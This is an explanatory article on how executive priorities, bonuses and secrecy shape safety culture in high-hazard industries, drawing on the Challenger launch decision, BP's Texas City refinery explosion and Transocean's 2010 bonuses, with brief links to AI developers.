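# How executive priorities and secrecy shape safety culture in dangerous industries and at AI developers

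## What safety culture is and how executives influence it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives in practice to safety against its other goals. Researchers and regulators mostly use the term for high-hazard organisations, such as reactor operators, airlines and refineries, whose failures can kill many people or cause large-scale damage. Some now apply the same thinking to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Executives influence safety culture in all these organisations by deciding what the organisation rewards and funds, and what its staff may tell each other and the public.

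The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The group left the term's meaning open, and the industry had no guidance on how to assess a plant's safety culture. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures, "as an overriding priority", that safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 definition, which appears in the International Commission on Radiological Protection's glossary entry *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

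*What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, collects several other definitions, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here", and accepts none of them as universal. The words "overriding priority" are also hard to take literally. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a report on commercial aviation, points out that an airline can be completely safe only by not flying, and that it must make a profit to survive. The chapter therefore treats safety culture as the priority an organisation gives to safety, which in a private company means priority relative to other goals. The 1991 nuclear text is also less absolute than its own definition when it later says that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives".

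### Culture, climate and two meanings of safety

The National Academies committee took its account of culture from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who distinguished three levels. Artefacts, such as the dress code or the way people get ahead, are the most visible level and the easiest to change. The second level is the values an organisation professes in mission statements and written policies. The deepest level, and the hardest to change, is the assumptions that staff share. Staff absorb these from the way important decisions went in the past, and take them so much for granted that they struggle to put them into words. An executive can quickly rewrite a mission statement, but employees will still expect conflicts between safety and output to be settled the way the last few were.

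Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what employees say, usually in a survey, about the priority given to safety at the time. If a restaurant's cooks throw out doubtful fish on a busy Saturday when nobody is watching, that is part of its culture, while their answers to the owner's questionnaire show its climate. The two can differ, and the National Academies committee warned that surveys capture culture only on the surface and at one moment. One survey the committee considered was carried out in 2023 by the office of the US Federal Aviation Administration that certifies aircraft and pilots. Officials took the answers to mean that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, but only 37 per cent of staff replied, compared with 70 per cent or more in similar surveys at the US nuclear regulator. Employees who were afraid to speak up may well have been less likely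 to reply, even though the survey was anonymous.

Safety can also be divided into personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, and process safety, which means preventing rare disasters such as explosions. An ice rink improves personal safety by laying rubber matting so that skaters don't slip on their way to the changing room, and process safety by testing its refrigeration pipes so that they don't release toxic ammonia into the hall. Managers can count slips every month to see whether the matting helps, but they can't judge the pipes by counting ammonia releases, because a rink may go many years without one even if its pipes are unsound.

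Much of the useful information about process safety comes from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The IAEA group recommended that plants also report errors with no apparent important consequences. Such reports depend on people choosing to make them, since nobody outside the plant will notice an event that caused no harm.

### Three accounts of how disasters happen

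Until the late 1970s, the causes of technological disasters were a question for engineers, according to the sociologist John Downer (2010) in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, changed that when he studied public inquiries and found that warnings had preceded the disasters, often for years. In Turner's account, *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them. A trigger then exposes the gap in the defences, the disaster follows, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, described what accumulates as latent errors, meaning mistakes that lie in a system without visible effect. Turner wanted to know why nobody uses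 the warnings in time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins drew five answers from Turner's book, which Chris Ansell relays in *Disaster Incubation*: nobody has the information; somebody notes it without grasping its importance; nobody puts the pieces together; staff do not pass bad news up to senior managers; or the information fits no category that the organisation uses.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents give no warning anyone could have recognised. In his terms, a system is complex if its parts interact in ways that people do not expect and cannot readily see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly and automatically for anyone to step in. Perrow's example of a tightly coupled system is a dam, where the failure of one component brings down others. His example of a complex but loosely coupled one is a university,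 which can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed cooling water, the backup valves were closed, a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve malfunctioned while its own indicator misled the operators. Such faults are common in plants, and nothing distinguished these ones before the accident. By "normal", Perrow meant inevitable, not common. He did not count Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or the gas release at Bhopal in India as normal accidents, and in a later passage reproduced in the retrospective article *Barry Turner*, he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes.

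A group of researchers around the University of California at Berkeley studied organisations that perform reliably under demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and looked for what they had in common. A high-reliability organisation runs a dangerous operation for long periods with very few serious failures, which the theory attributes to the way its people organise their work. Perrow himself pointed out that accident investigators examine only systems that failed and never similar ones that did not. Studying reliable organisations makes up for this weakness but has the opposite one, since a good record may owe something to luck. Leveson and Dulac (2009) describe normal accident theory and the high-reliability school as the two prominent sociological accounts of safety, and whether they contradict each other is still in dispute.

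Executives have a different job under each of the three accounts. If Turner is right, their task is mainly to get hold of information that already exists somewhere in the organisation. On the Berkeley group's view, they can build an organisation that catches trouble early. Under Perrow's theory, their options for one class of system are to make it simpler, loosen its coupling, or not build it.

### What executives control

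The advisory group behind the 1991 IAEA text wrote that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management", a claim that most of the later literature takes for granted. This was the common view of the group's members, and they offered no comparison of plants to support it. They did break it down into things that an outsider could check. They expected every organisation to reply that it did all this already, so they added an appendix of questions that are harder to answer with a policy statement.

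Executives influence safety first through budgets, which determine whether enough experienced people are available to do safety work without haste. The group asked whether the company's top management reviews what the safety function needs and what those reviews lead to. It wanted a written policy that safety overrides production and project deadlines if necessary. It also asked how often production interferes with planned training, which is a better test than a written policy because training is among the easiest things to postpone.

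Employees learn what the organisation actually values from its decisions on pay and promotion. The group did not want plants to base incentives on output alone, and it asked whether anyone could name a case in which a candidate's attitude to safety had decided a promotion. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares past disasters with current AI development. According to the paper, incentives usually shift effort away from assessing a product's risks and towards making it do more, because people see risk assessment as a source of cost and delay.

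Executives also decide who may stop work. The 1991 text includes no formal right for workers to do so, but it covers what managers do when a safety problem delays a reactor's restart, and whether they use the occasion to show staff that safety comes first. A company can easily grant a right to stop work, but whether workers use it will depend a good deal on what happened to the last person who did.

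Finally, executives control disclosure inside and outside the organisation. They decide how openly managers deal with the regulator, whether required reports arrive on time, and whether a junior employee can take a concern directly to the head of the plant. The advisory group accepted that managers must discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but warned them against punishing errors in a way that encourages concealment. In passages that *Barry Turner* quotes, Turner observed that powerful groups specify which hazards an organisation recognises. Employees may never report a worry about a hazard that isn't officially recognised.

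### How priorities return as information

These powers interact. Executives' priorities affect what the organisation rewards, and rewards affect what people report. Those reports limit what executives know when they make their next decisions, including what to prioritise. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster, and they say that in many catastrophes people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them.

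In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant can make 100 tonnes of product a day, or 9,000 tonnes in a 90-day quarter. Head office pays the plant manager a bonus for reaching a target of 8,900 tonnes. Two weeks before the quarter ends, the plant has lost half a day's production to small stoppages, and the manager expects to finish with 8,950 tonnes. Then a technician finds a valve leaking flammable vapour. The vapour has not caught fire, so this is a near miss. A proper repair would shut the plant for three days and reduce output by 300 tonnes. That would leave the total at 8,650 tonnes, which is 250 below the target.

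The manager has the technician fit a clamp, logs the valve as something to watch, and schedules the repair for the following quarter. Her report to head office accurately shows 8,950 tonnes, no injuries and no shutdowns for repair. Head office concludes that the plant is running well, raises the target to 8,950 and trims the maintenance budget. The new target leaves room for only half a lost day in the quarter, down from one, and the repair still needs three. The technician has also seen the repair postponed after finding a leak, and may look less hard for the next one.

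This can happen without the manager being reckless or dishonest. She may believe the clamp will hold, and she may be right. But the people who set the target don't know that they made the repair harder, and they can't learn about the valve from the injury count they see, because it measures personal safety.

Head office could change the manager's incentive by lowering her target by 100 tonnes for each day lost to a safety repair. The three-day shutdown would then reduce the target to 8,600 tonnes, and she would earn her bonus with 8,650. Some managers would try to pass off ordinary breakdowns as safety repairs, so someone would have to check. For that sort of problem, the IAEA group proposed an independent unit inside the company that scrutinises safety practices at the plant and reports to senior management. That unit would tell head office about the valve before it set the next target,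 even if the manager left it out of her report.

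## How schedule and cost pressure wears away safety margins

The plant manager who clamped a leaking valve to protect her quarterly target made one small, understandable concession. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at the Risø National Laboratory, wanted to explain what happens when many people in an organisation make such concessions for years. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) uses court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters to argue that the organisations drifted towards their accidents under pressure to cut costs, and that the accidents were not caused by a coincidence of separate errors.

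### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen's diagram shows an area enclosed by three limits. An organisation that crosses the first goes out of business. One that crosses the second asks more work of its staff than they will accept. One that crosses the third is operating unsafely and may have an accident if it cannot get back in time. Inside the area, people have some freedom in how they work because instructions never cover every circumstance.

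A point inside the area represents how people work at a given moment. It moves at random because conditions vary from day to day and people try out better methods. Rasmussen compared this to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Two steady forces also act on the point. Managers push it away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and employees push it away from overload by finding ways to save effort. Both forces push it towards the safety limit, so over time it will very likely drift there. Safety campaigns push the other way. Rasmussen also drew a line inside the safety limit to show where people believe the limit is, and the gap between that line and the real limit is their margin for error.

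An organisation can usually tell when it is near the first two limits, because its accounts show a loss or its staff complain. The safety limit gives much less warning. Hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, which means having several safeguards in a row so that no single failure causes harm. If one safeguard lapses, nothing happens, so people may not notice. The limit also moves, because how far one department can safely relax its precautions depends on which precautions other departments have already relaxed. Nobody on the job sees all of these changes, so people often learn where the limit was only by crossing it.

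Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision maker was trying to do a job cheaply, and none could see how all the decisions combined. One crew member's lapse could then set off an accident that those decisions had made possible. Rasmussen argued that in such cases, if one lapse is prevented, another will very likely cause the accident later.

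The model suggests that some familiar remedies are weaker than they seem. Executives can add a safeguard, but people tend to use up the extra margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns work only while managers keep them going, because the pressure against safety never stops. Rasmussen thought it more promising to identify the safety limit explicitly, show it to the people doing the work and let them learn to cope near it. His diagram describes a tendency and has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how close an organisation is to an accident. Most of his evidence also came from organisations that had already had an accident.

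### The shuttle's promised flight rate

The drift can be traced over several years in the case of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident.

NASA had promised far more shuttle flights than it could deliver. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), one early plan assumed a mission a week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Commission found that NASA had not based that figure on an assessment of its resources. The nine flights of 1985 already strained the system. After the accident, a National Academies assessment found that the three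 remaining orbiters could sustain eight to ten flights a year if nothing major went wrong. At the same rate per orbiter, the four that NASA had before the accident might have managed 11 to 13 a year, about half the projected 24.

In its recommendation on the flight rate, the Commission blamed this partly on the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher, which it said created a "relentless pressure" (reproduced in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*). It also faulted managers for putting the schedule first and treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle while it was still experimental (UPI, 1986).

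### How damage to the seals became acceptable

Cost influenced the space shuttle's booster from the start. In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol, a Utah company later called Morton Thiokol, to build it. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol's design last of four, but its proposal was the cheapest, and the selection officials thought the technical weaknesses were easy to correct.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure where the designers had expected it to close, so the backup ring might lose contact with the metal. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. Leon Ray, an engineer there, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable,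 but NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design.

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Marshall did not log the damage in its tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the joint had no dependable backup. Shuttle rules required one, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying and approved one in March 1983, days before the next launch. The Rogers Commission reported that interviews with two NASA officials indicated the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, the official who approved the waiver, denied that it was connected to the flight.

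More damage appeared in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst, and a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent. Marshall therefore recorded that the problem need not delay future launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He had compared the 0.125 inches missing from a ring that sealed in a test with the worst damage seen in a segment joint, rather than the worst predicted.

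Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks, and this test was itself causing damage. To make sure the putty was not hiding a bad seal, NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure, eventually to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them in jets. Inspectors had found damage in only one segment joint during the first nine flights, but after the increase they found it on more than half of all missions. Engineers and managers at both organisations knew of the link and accepted the higher pressure because it made the check more reliable.

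In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas leaked past the primary rings in two segment joints, leaving black soot, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have one too. It judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the matter reached NASA's top-level review, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature. Later that year Thiokol tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. The rubber kept contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

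A flight in April 1985 showed that the calculation behind the 1984 decision was wrong. The primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement that staff address the problem before each flight, but then waived it for the next six flights and for Challenger's final one.

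The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known anomaly because it has not yet caused a disaster. At first, any contact between the gas and the rings counted as a sign of trouble. By 1985 managers were judging new damage mainly against earlier damage, so each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

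### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On 27 January NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. Their colleague Allan McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, got NASA to set up a telephone conference. The main call began at 8:45 that evening, and the Rogers Commission later reconstructed it from testimony from people on both sides.

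Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would harden the rubber and slow its movement into the gap, like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might already have opened too far for the backup to work. He pointed to the black soot from the 53°F flight. Somebody replied that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, in October 1985. Boisjoly said that flight had left much less soot, but he could not quantify his concern when others asked him to.

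Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. Mulloy rejected their reasoning. He cited tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although these had used a laboratory rig and not a real joint. He also expected one working seal to be enough. He objected to adding a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule, and complained that night that it might keep NASA from flying until April. Mulloy later said people had quoted this last remark out of context, and that he believed only those with him in Florida had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

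Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading anyone. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". But Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Four managers then agreed that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the backup would seal if the primary failed. At about 11 pm Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke.

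Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he did not notice the reversal until days later. Feynman pointed out that they could never have proved this. Five of the six joints between the two boosters' segments held the next morning, so an engineer who had "proved" that seals fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of them. The usual requirement to show that the motor was ready would have led to a different result, because nobody could have shown from flight experience that the joints were safe at about 31°F (−1°C), their temperature at launch.

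The engineers also had better evidence than they used. Both sides looked only at flights with damaged segment joints, and the temperatures of those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

### Calculation or mistake

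The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It did not conclude that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, though many people read its findings that way. According to its report, the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. As NASA's history of the Marshall centre, *Power to Explore*, summarises the Commission's view, managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, wording that leaves room for a mistake.

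Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had made NASA's managers look amoral and calculating. After years of research, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the accident was a disastrous mistake made by people who followed the rules as they had come to understand them after years of small adjustments. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she called the rule violations "alleged" because what looked like a violation on the eve of the launch looked different once she had traced the earlier decisions. Until her book appeared, according to Astronomy magazine, the leading theory was groupthink, in which members of a close group put harmony before criticism. That theory fits the silence at the end of the call but not the two hours of open argument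 before it.

Several facts suggest that managers put the schedule first. The 1983 waiver allowed a flight that was days away to proceed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to. Mulloy testified that a launch constraint meant only that staff must address the problem before each flight. A 1980 Marshall letter was stricter, requiring the constraint to stay until staff had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on that flight, but the O-ring damage kept recurring.

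Other facts fit Vaughan's reading better. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures, and McDonald had signed the letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem, so the men who opposed the launch had accepted the damage too. In January 1985 Mulloy had ordered a review of every case of O-ring erosion, which someone trying to hide the danger would be unlikely to do. Hardy would not overrule the contractor. NASA had called off a launch that same day because of wind. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have had a strong reason to avoid an accident, since the loss of Challenger grounded the shuttle for more than two years.

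Vaughan's explanation accounts for the teleconference better than deliberate risk-taking does. The waiver and the attempt to close the problem are harder to reconcile with her explanation, because in both cases officials seem to have changed the formal status of a hazard while the hazard remained. But Vaughan does not dismiss production pressure. According to AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government site on patient safety, her book adds two other causes: the normalisation of deviance, and the scattering of knowledge among separate groups, which is part of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The promised flight rate could therefore have affected what managers regarded as normal without any of them deciding to put the schedule before safety.

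The dispute matters to executives because the two explanations call for different remedies. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the "amoral calculator" as someone who breaks a rule when the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. Executives can deter such people with heavier penalties and better inspection, or dismiss them. Penalties will do little to change the behaviour of managers who believe they are complying, and their replacements will inherit the same idea of what is normal. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If Vaughan is right, executives need to check whether their targets match the resources they provide, and to have somebody compare each anomaly with the original design instead of with the last flight.

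### Why most organisations under pressure avoid disaster

Production pressure alone cannot explain why a few organisations fail, because nearly every organisation is under it. Airlines, refineries and hospitals all work to schedules and budgets, and most of them never have a disaster. Perrow's point that investigators examine only systems that failed applies here too.

A clean safety record is weak evidence of how much margin remains. At the end of 1985 the shuttle had never lost a crew, and an outside observer might have counted NASA among the organisations that coped well with pressure. Organisations also differ in how strongly they resist pressure. Participants at a 1989 World Bank workshop discussed high-reliability organisations, the kind the Berkeley group studied, which work efficiently and safely even close to the limit. Rasmussen's model allows for this, since he thought people could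 learn to work near a limit they can see.

Who can stop the work probably matters too. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, and he both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. The Commission found that NASA had no system that required constraints and waivers to be brought to all levels of management, and the senior officials who might have questioned them did not know they existed. If only an independent engineer could have lifted the constraint, Mulloy would have had to justify each flight to someone who was not responsible for the schedule. One accident is not enough evidence to judge how often such an arrangement prevents others, and an independent engineer who had watched the damage build up might also have come to accept it.

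A limit fixed in advance avoids some of that weakness, because nobody has to win an argument about it the night before a launch. NASA had written launch criteria, but none covered the temperature of the joints. Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, told the Commission that he would have expected the criteria to include the 53°F limit, and that he would not have launched if he had known of it.

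## How pay and performance targets direct executives' attention

Like launch criteria, the formula for managers' bonuses is a rule that an organisation writes before it comes under pressure. The formula lists a few results and gives each a weight, and busy managers watch those results closely. In hazardous industries the safety result has often been the injury rate, which a plant can lower even while its pipes corrode. The rate is usually the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers.

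### Why a yearly bonus misses rare disasters

Suppose a plant records 20 injuries a year. If the manager cuts that to 10, she can show head office the improvement within a year. Suppose the plant also has a 1 in 500 chance of a major explosion each year. About 99 out of 100 managers in her position would complete a five-year posting without one.

If she saved money on maintenance in a way that doubled the risk, to 1 in 250 a year, her chance of five years without an explosion would still be about 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a careful manager. Head office could not tell the two apart by their records, because nearly all managers of either kind would have no explosions.

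A bonus for avoiding explosions would hardly change a plant manager's incentive to cut maintenance. If the cut doubles the annual risk of an explosion from 1 in 500 to 2 in 500, and the company pays her $50,000 for each year without one, the added risk costs her $100 a year on average. If the savings also earn her a $20,000 annual bonus for meeting a cost target, she comes out $19,900 ahead. Few managers would reason so coldly, and this one works at the plant, where an explosion could hurt her too. But the cost target visibly rewards the cut, and she sees no annual figure that would give her a reason to reconsider it.

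The same risk is much harder to ignore at head office. A company with 100 such plants should expect an explosion about once every five years, and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any five-year period. The group executives who set plant managers' targets should therefore expect a disaster, even though each manager can reasonably expect never to see one.

People can also meet a target for reported injuries by leaving injuries unreported. A worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet if reporting it would cost the whole shift a bonus, and a supervisor may encourage him to. Staff who learn not to report injuries may also fail to report leaks.

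### The explosion at Texas City

BP acquired an oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, operators there were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, the operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot (52 m) tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 pm the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control-room screen showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had also failed to sound.

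The liquid overflowed, passed through the relief valves and shot out of a 1950s stack with no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour, which exploded at 1:20 pm. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. Those killed were in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet (37 m) to the drum below the stack.

The operators kept the outlet valve closed, contrary to the written procedure, but managers' earlier decisions had made their job harder. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's gauge was faulty. In 2002 BP engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

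Amoco began the spending cuts that BP continued. Maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25 per cent by 2001. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City reduced its fixed costs by 23 per cent within a year. In a 2002 review, BP attributed the plant's poor condition to a decade of maintenance cuts. In late 2004, after three workers had died at the refinery that year, executives asked for another 25 per cent cut. The refinery's head got less than half of that cut reversed.

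Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. BP also compared its refineries with competitors' using figures from Solomon Associates, a benchmarking firm, which did not cover process safety. Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and its managers adopted a goal of cutting the excess. The benchmark did not distinguish between high spending due to waste and high spending due to a plant's bad condition.

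### What BP rewarded and monitored

The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost at 50 per cent and safety at 10 per cent. In 2003 and 2004, the safety part depended entirely on the recordable injury rate. Before that, the formula also included the share of process-safety tasks, such as correcting faults found in audits, that staff completed on time. Staff completed 95 per cent of these tasks on time in 2002 but only 79 per cent in 2004, when the target was 90 per cent. The refinery's process-safety manager said the share had fallen since BP removed it from the formula.

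This is the closest the Texas City evidence comes to an experiment on bonuses, but it is weak because budgets and managers changed in the same years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that staff often ticked off safety tasks they had not done. Some of the 95 per cent may therefore have been recorded but not done, and the bonus may have encouraged these false records too.

The warnings reached senior people. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, found more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and raised the possibility of a major accident. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. BP's investigators wrote that the incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". That August the process-safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for over 90 per cent of the year's process-safety losses across BP's refineries.

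At the end of 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants' explanation was that managers were judged on injuries during their own tenure, while the effects of postponed maintenance might appear under a successor. The plant had had nine managers since 1997, so most of them could expect to leave before a neglected pipe failed.

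In July 2004 BP's Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the head of the company's refining and marketing business. The vice president responsible for safety in refining later told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery, but did not because injury rates had improved. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery warned in its safety plan that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and thanked them for efforts that had persuaded a senior executive to raise everyone's bonus.

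After three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, three of the company's process-safety engineers, one of them from Texas City, had already published an article warning that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. BP did not change what it measured. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, could also miss process-safety risks because it directed its inspections mainly at workplaces with high injury rates.

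BP's board saw even less. The company required its refineries to report deaths, injuries and spills, but did not require explicit measures of process safety. Reports to the board did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City in 2004. A board committee monitored safety, but no director had specific responsibility for it or any background in refining or process safety. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the federal investigation, said in a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007) that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and risk information. The second possibility fits better for the executives in charge of refining, two of whom visited Houston five weeks before the explosion and heard about the survey, the deaths and the unfinished safety tasks.

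BP disputed part of this account. Its spokesman said a 70 per cent fall in injury rates had led the company to believe conditions were improving, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. He added that BP's own investigation had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause. Federal investigators concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives had impaired process safety at the refinery.

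At the investigators' request, BP also set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable, and noted that other companies also relied on injury rates. The panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld funding from safety projects to save money. Under its terms of reference, the panel was not to assign blame or duplicate the search for the accident's causes.

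These positions conflict less than they seem to. An executive who cuts every site's budget by the same percentage can weaken a refinery without intending to withhold money from safety. The cut would not count as an immediate cause either, because engineers use that term for things like a closed valve or a faulty gauge. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board makes a strong case that the cuts left the refinery with worse equipment and less training. It is harder to show that the bonus formula changed anyone's behavior, because executives who cared about cost would have pushed for savings without it.

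### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

The drilling contractor Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that exploded and caught fire on 20 April 2010 while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The company's annual statement to shareholders still called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It based this claim on its fleet-wide rates of recordable incidents and potential severity.

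Safety determined a quarter of Transocean executives' cash bonuses, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011), and the chief executive, Steve Newman, received a total bonus of $374,062. The company took some account of the deaths. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) reported that it paid 67 per cent of the target for the safety part, when it could have paid 115 per cent. After the press coverage, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

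The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, asked Transocean to justify its claim. According to the company's reply, which reproduced the questions (Transocean, 2011), the regulator asked how the Deepwater Horizon's severity score compared with those of about 120 other rigs. It also asked why the directors who set pay had withheld bonuses because of deaths in 2008 and 2009 but awarded them based on the safety measures for 2010.

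Transocean may well have calculated its figures correctly. A rate that counts recordable incidents across a large fleet can fall if many rigs have fewer minor injuries, even in a year when one rig burns and sinks. In the earlier decisions, its directors had overridden the formula after deaths, but they used this discretion more sparingly in 2010, after a far worse accident.

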